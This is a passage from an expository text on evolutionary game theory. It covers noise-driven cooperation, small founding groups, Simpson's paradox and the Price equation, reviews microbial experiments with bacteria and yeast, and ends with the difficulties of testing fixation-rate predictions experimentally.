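Demographic noise fades as a population grows, but fluctuations that affect everyone at once, such as a bad harvest, do not. In October 2025, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, analysed games whose payoffs change at random from one time step to the next, in the same way for the whole population. If x is the cooperators' share, the replicator equation becomes

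dx/dt = wx(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²],

where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and σ_C and σ_D measure how much each type's payoff fluctuates. The new term helps whichever type is in the minority. Suppose that cooperators are 10 per cent of the population, a good period doubles their ratio to defectors and a bad one halves it. Their share then becomes 18.2 or 5.3 per cent, which averages 11.7.

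One of the paper's examples is a game with payoffs a = 1, b = −1, c = 8 and d = 0, in which defectors normally take over. Each payoff fluctuates in proportion to its average. At w = 0.1, the equation allows a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors once the standard deviation exceeds about 3.9 times the average payoff, but a few cooperators among defectors still die out. Above about 4.5 times, cooperators can invade however rare they are. They never reach half the population in this game, because at that point the new term vanishes and the defectors' average advantage remains.

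When fluctuations are 4.5 times the average, all payoffs change sign in about two periods out of five, and cooperators earn more than defectors in those periods. Under stronger selection, the fluctuations only need to be about as large as the payoffs themselves. The effect is the same for several models of reproduction and imitation, but it disappears in the Fermi process.

Other recent models include noise that persists in large populations. In *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026), cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors deplete it, and random variation in the supply affects the outcome even when the population is infinite. *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation* (2026) finds that rapidly changing noise widens the range of conditions in which cooperators can invade defectors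 and persist, but also the range in which the whole population dies out.

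## Small founding groups and the microbial experiments

The noise-driven reversal in steady populations weakens as the habitat grows. But starting groups with few founders can help cooperators even if each group later grows to millions.

### Two founders or many

Suppose that half of a very large population cooperates and that each new group starts with two individuals drawn at random. A quarter of the groups then start with two cooperators, half with one of each type and a quarter with two defectors. Cooperators help everyone in their group to grow, so the groups reach 300, 200 and 100 individuals respectively. Inside the mixed groups defectors reproduce faster, and the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. For every four groups, the result is:

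| Founders | Groups | Individuals per group | Cooperators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| One of each | 2 | 200 | 90 |
| Two defectors | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Cooperators now make up 480 of 800 individuals, or 60 per cent, although their share did not rise in any group. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the groups with the most cooperators have grown the most, so they count for more in the overall share.

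In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. If all groups start at the same size, W is a group's final size, x its starting share of cooperators and Δx the change in that share, the overall share changes by

[Cov(W, x) + average of W × Δx] / average of W.

The covariance measures how strongly final size varies with the starting share of cooperators. In the example, the covariance is 25, the second term is −5 and the average size is 200, so the rise is (25 − 5)/200, or 10 percentage points.

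We can calculate the effect of more founders by assuming that a group with a share x of cooperators grows to 100 + 200x individuals while x falls by 0.2x(1 − x). These rules reproduce the table above. With F randomly sampled founders per group and an overall cooperator share of x̄, the groups' starting shares have a variance of x̄(1 − x̄)/F, so having ten times as many founders reduces the variance to a tenth. At x̄ = 1/2, the covariance between group size and starting share is 50/F, and the loss inside groups is 10(1 − 1/F). Subtracting the loss from the covariance and dividing by the mean group size of 200 gives a change in the overall share of 0.3/F − 0.05.

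| Founder number F | Typical deviation of a group's share from 50% | Groups with only one type | Cooperators after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 29 points | 25% | 55% |
| 6 | 20 points | 3% | 50% |
| 20 | 11 points | almost none | 46.5% |
| 100 | 5 points | almost none | 45.3% |

The two effects cancel when each group has six founders. With a hundred founders, nearly every group has about the same mix as the whole population, and cooperators lose almost as much as they would in a single large group.

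### Growth from a few cells

Groups that start out identical can also drift apart while they are small. The simplest model of this is an urn with marbles of two colours. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Early draws can change the mixture a great deal, but later ones hardly matter because the urn then holds many marbles. The fraction of each colour settles at a random value, whereas drift in a Moran process continues until only one type is left. If the urn starts with F marbles and a fraction x of them are one colour, the final fraction of that colour has variance x(1 − x)/(F + 1). Half of that variance arises by the time the number of marbles has doubled.

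*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this model with two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. Neither strain had an advantage in the iron-rich medium. Each trial used 120 wells, which started with an average of about 3 to 20 cells each. The mixtures after growth matched the urn model. Wells that ended with only one strain had started with only that strain.

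Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010) added selection in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*. In their model, defectors have a small advantage s in relative birth rate, but everyone's birth rate is multiplied by 1 + px, where x is the group's share of cooperators and p measures how much cooperation speeds up growth. Deaths become more frequent as the group fills its habitat, which supports about K defectors or (1 + p)K cooperators.

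The simulations used 10,000 groups for each setting, with s = 0.05, p = 10 and K = 100. All groups began with half cooperators, so the differences between them came only from chance births and deaths. An extra cooperator in the first few births made a group grow faster, and an extra defector slowed it down. The cooperators' overall share rose for a while, especially when groups started with two or four individuals rather than twelve. Without random fluctuations, the same model predicts a steady decline in that share.

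The rise is temporary because cooperative groups pull ahead only while they are growing. Defectors keep gaining inside every mixed group even after it nears the limit of its habitat, and the group then shrinks. In the version without random fluctuations, a group with half cooperators grows toward about 600 individuals, then falls back to 100 as the cooperators disappear.

Price's equation also shows roughly how many founders are too many. Early in growth, differences between groups raise the cooperators' share at a rate of p times the variance, which is about x(1 − x)/F. Selection inside groups lowers it at a rate of s(1 + px)x(1 − x). The first effect is larger if

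sF < p/(1 + px).

Melbinger and colleagues give this boundary for large founding groups. With the values above, it is about 33 founders. Reducing the selective disadvantage from 5 to 1 per cent raises it to about 167. If founding is also random, the variance nearly doubles and cooperators can tolerate more founders.

*Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (2011) examines the same growth model in more detail. The rise in the cooperators' share lasts longer with fewer founders. As founders are added, the rise gets shorter until, at the boundary, its duration drops abruptly from a finite time to zero. Beyond that point, the cooperators' share falls from the start.

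### Mixing before the gain is lost

A temporary rise in the cooperators' share can become permanent if the groups mix before it fades and new groups then form at random. If this happens after every round in the worked example, cooperators take over from any starting share when each group has two to four founders. With five to nine founders, cooperators and defectors coexist, in equal numbers when there are six, and with ten or more, cooperators disappear.

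Cooperators face no invasion barrier in this example. When they are very rare and groups have two founders, almost every cooperator shares its group with one defector. The cooperator doubles the group's size, and its descendants make up 45 per cent of the enlarged group, so the cooperators' overall share grows 1.8-fold per round. TFT has no such advantage when it is rare in a single large population.

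Cremer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which regrouping can maintain cooperation. If groups mix early, cooperators benefit from the faster growth of cooperative groups, including mixed ones, and can coexist with defectors. If groups mix late, defectors have taken over most mixed groups, and cooperators survive mainly in groups that contain nobody else. Their overall share after one long round is then

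(1 + p)(1 − s)P / [(1 + p)(1 − s)P + 1 − P],

where P is the probability that a group consists only of cooperators.

With late mixing, cooperators again spread only if they start above a threshold share of the population. If P is just the chance that all F founders are cooperators, x̄^F, and p = 10 and s = 0.05, the threshold is about 11 per cent with two founders. With five it is about 73 per cent, because groups of five cooperators are rare unless most of the population cooperates. Cremer and colleagues report that with small groups and early mixing, cooperation can evolve even from a single mutant. The timing of dispersal can therefore matter as much as the number of founders.

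*Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* applies Price's equation to a similar cycle of seeding, growth and pooling. A strain whose share falls within each group can also increase its share overall here, if its starting share in a group correlates strongly enough with the group's final size.

### Engineered bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, reproduced the paradox in the laboratory using two strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters. Non-producers carry the resistance gene and respond to the signal but do not make it. Adding a synthetic version of the signal made non-producers grow faster in the antibiotic, which confirmed that too little signal had been limiting their growth.

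In the first experiment, the researchers set the starting share of producers in each culture instead of leaving it to random founding. In 21 trials, they grew cultures with producer shares from 0 to 100 per cent in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers in every mixed culture, but cultures that started with more producers became much larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between starting share and final size. When the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and the rise was similar in all 19 trials in which they measured it. The pool excluded pure cultures, so the result clearly shows that producers can gain share overall while losing it in every mixed group.

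They then let the differences arise by chance, diluting a half-and-half mixture into 288 wells so that the wells received an average of 2.4, 4.8, 9.6, 19.2 or 200 founders. The founders first multiplied without the antibiotic, and the researchers then moved a sample from each well into the antibiotic for 12 hours. The producers' overall share rose when the founders were few enough.

In the last experiment, producers started at 10 per cent of the population. The researchers repeated the cycle five times with an average of two to three founders per well, pooling all the wells after each round. By the end, producers made up more than 95 per cent, so the ratio of producers to non-producers had nearly tripled per round on average.

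The number of founders per well follows a Poisson distribution in such a dilution, so some wells receive none. With an average of 2.4 founders per well and equal shares of the two strains, about 46 per cent of the occupied wells start with only one strain. With an average of 9.6, fewer than 2 per cent do. Much of the producers' success with very few founders therefore probably came from pure producer wells outgrowing pure non-producer wells. This is still an effect of random founding, but it depends less on what happens inside mixed groups than the name of the paradox suggests.

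The result also depends on when growth stops. Chuang and colleagues point out that cultures with 20 and 80 per cent producers would reach similar sizes if they had time to use up their resources. The producer-rich cultures would then contribute no more cells to the pool than the others, and the paradox would disappear.

### A public good that loses its value

*Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (Becker, Wienand and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that followed the rise and fall of cooperation within a single round. The experiment used pyoverdine, a natural public good that *Pseudomonas putida* releases to collect iron. One strain always produced it and the other never did. In a medium with almost no available iron, non-producers could not grow on their own. Producers allowed both strains to grow, but grew 3 to 10 per cent more slowly than non-producers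 when iron was available.

The researchers filled 96 wells with about 10,000 cells each and used rolls of three dice to set the share of producers in each well, which averaged about 33 per cent. The dice were meant to imitate the differences between small founding groups. They produced about as much variance as groups of five random founders would have, according to the formula x̄(1 − x̄)/F. The experiment therefore tests the effect of these differences during growth, but it does not vary the number of founders.

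Growth began after about two hours and ended after about eight. The overall share of producers rose from 33 to about 50 per cent, dropped sharply to about 20 per cent, and then stayed between 20 and 30 per cent for at least 24 hours. Whether producers appeared to be winning or losing therefore depended on when the wells were pooled.

The rise ended because pyoverdine is very stable and builds up in the medium. Above a concentration of about one micromolar, additional pyoverdine no longer speeds up growth. Wells with few producers reached that level later, but they caught up with wells that had already used up their resources. In a model based on the measured costs and benefits, all wells with producers end at the same population size, so the overall share of producers cannot end above its starting value. The model matched the rise and the final level but not the sharp dip in between, which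 Becker and colleagues attribute to a change in the cells' metabolism.

Repeated regrouping was not feasible in this system because, with only a few founders per well, many cells would die for lack of iron before enough pyoverdine accumulated. Becker and colleagues suggest that an initial phase of growth without iron shortage might solve the problem. The *E. coli* experiment had such a phase, which may be one reason its five rounds worked.

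Having very few founders can also hurt cooperators if cooperation requires two different partners. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* simulated pairs of cooperators that feed each other and compete with cheaters. With fewer than one founder per compartment on average, the partners rarely met. With about ten, almost every compartment contained several pairs, and one more cooperator made little difference. Cooperators did best with an average of one to two founders per compartment.

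Outside the laboratory, where nobody dilutes the population on purpose, defectors may cause the dilution themselves. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria need a public good to survive a lethal stress. As cheaters spread, the population collapses, which creates groups with different compositions. Cooperation can then recover. An increase in cheaters may therefore come shortly before cooperation recovers, although in an ordinary well-mixed model it would signal the cooperators' decline.

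### Yeast on agar and other long experiments

Cells on a solid surface stay close to their relatives, unlike bacteria in a shaken well, which mix freely. Constable and colleagues discuss an experiment, published by MacLean and Brandon in 2008, in which yeast that produces the sugar-digesting enzyme invertase competed on agar with yeast that does not. Non-producers started at 1 per cent of the population and were undetectable after around 800 generations. During the competition, a mutant appeared that made about one and a half times as much enzyme as ordinary producers and lived at higher densities, but it showed no appreciable advantage over them in separate trials.

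Constable and colleagues note that the result agrees with their prediction that dense populations of producers resist invasion. The result agrees equally well with a simpler explanation, in which producers on agar live next to other producers and share most of the released sugar with them. The experiment did not vary population size, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because it also started with producers in the majority, it shows that cooperation can withstand rare defectors on a surface, but it does not show that a lone cooperator can replace a population of defectors.

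*Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* studies the role of space more directly, again with cooperators that need each other. Their success depended on how far apart they started and how quickly they grew towards each other, so the arrangement of the founders mattered as well as their number.

Another difficulty with long experiments is that the strains themselves evolve. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew yeast that releases sugar together with yeast that only consumes it. After about 200 generations, the cooperators had increased in all parallel lines, and the game between the two strains had changed. In each line, duplicated stretches of DNA had probably allowed the cooperators to keep more of the sugar for themselves.

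Costs may have changed in a similar way in a recent experiment with myxobacteria, which survive starvation by gathering into spore-filled fruiting bodies. Most of the cells die in the process, so cooperation is very costly. According to *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, variants that were good at forming fruiting bodies evolved under a 1 per cent bottleneck. In the accompanying model, the outcome depends mainly on the cost of cooperation and how much of its benefit cooperators keep. A bottleneck this narrow can still leave many founders. One per cent of a hundred million cells is a million, and random sampling hardly changes the mixture in a sample of that size.

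### Why nobody has tested the curve of Nρ

The *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* experiments give good evidence that differences between groups can help cooperators, and the agar experiments do the same for spatial structure. None of them measured how the relative fixation rate Nρ rises and falls with population size, and apparently no one has yet. They don't show whether selection favours a lone TFT player in a well-mixed population of 250 and opposes it in one of 5,000.

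The strains are also unsuitable for testing the favourable range. Producers of a public good that everyone shares equally are unconditional cooperators, so in a well-mixed population of fixed size their Nρ should be below 1 at every N. The test would need a cooperative strain that does slightly badly when rare but well when common.

The number of replicates depends strongly on which part of the curve an experimenter wants to see. In the ten-round game with w = 0.1, TFT's chance of taking over a population of 250 is 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for a neutral mutant. Five hundred replicates would produce about nine takeovers instead of two, which is a clear difference. The two ends of the curve are harder:

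- In a population of four, the chances are 26.2 and 25 per cent. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 5,000 replicates.
- In a population of 5,000, a neutral mutant takes over once in 5,000 attempts. An experimenter would need about 15,000 attempts without a single takeover to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that TFT does worse than that.

Testing the one-third rule under truly weak selection is harder still. With N = 100 and w = 0.0001, TFT's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral 1 per cent by only about 0.02 percentage points, and detecting that difference takes nearly 800,000 replicates. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed avoiding this by measuring fitness in a large population with one third cooperators. But that tests only whether the payoffs meet the rule's condition, not whether takeovers become more frequent as a result.

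Each replicate also has to start with exactly one mutant. Diluting to an average of one cell per well leaves 37 per cent of wells with none and 26 per cent with two or more, so the experimenter would have to sort or count individual cells. The population must then stay at a known size until one strain is gone. But microbes in a fresh well multiply, and as in the urn model, the proportions of the two strains may settle long before either disappears.

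Finally, the experimenter has to know the payoffs accurately enough to calculate the expected curve. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, producing pyoverdine reduced fitness by about 3 per cent when the researchers replaced the medium every hour and by about 10 per cent when they did not replace it. For TFT, a similar threefold uncertainty in selection intensity around w = 0.01 would move the upper end of the favourable range by many thousands of individuals.
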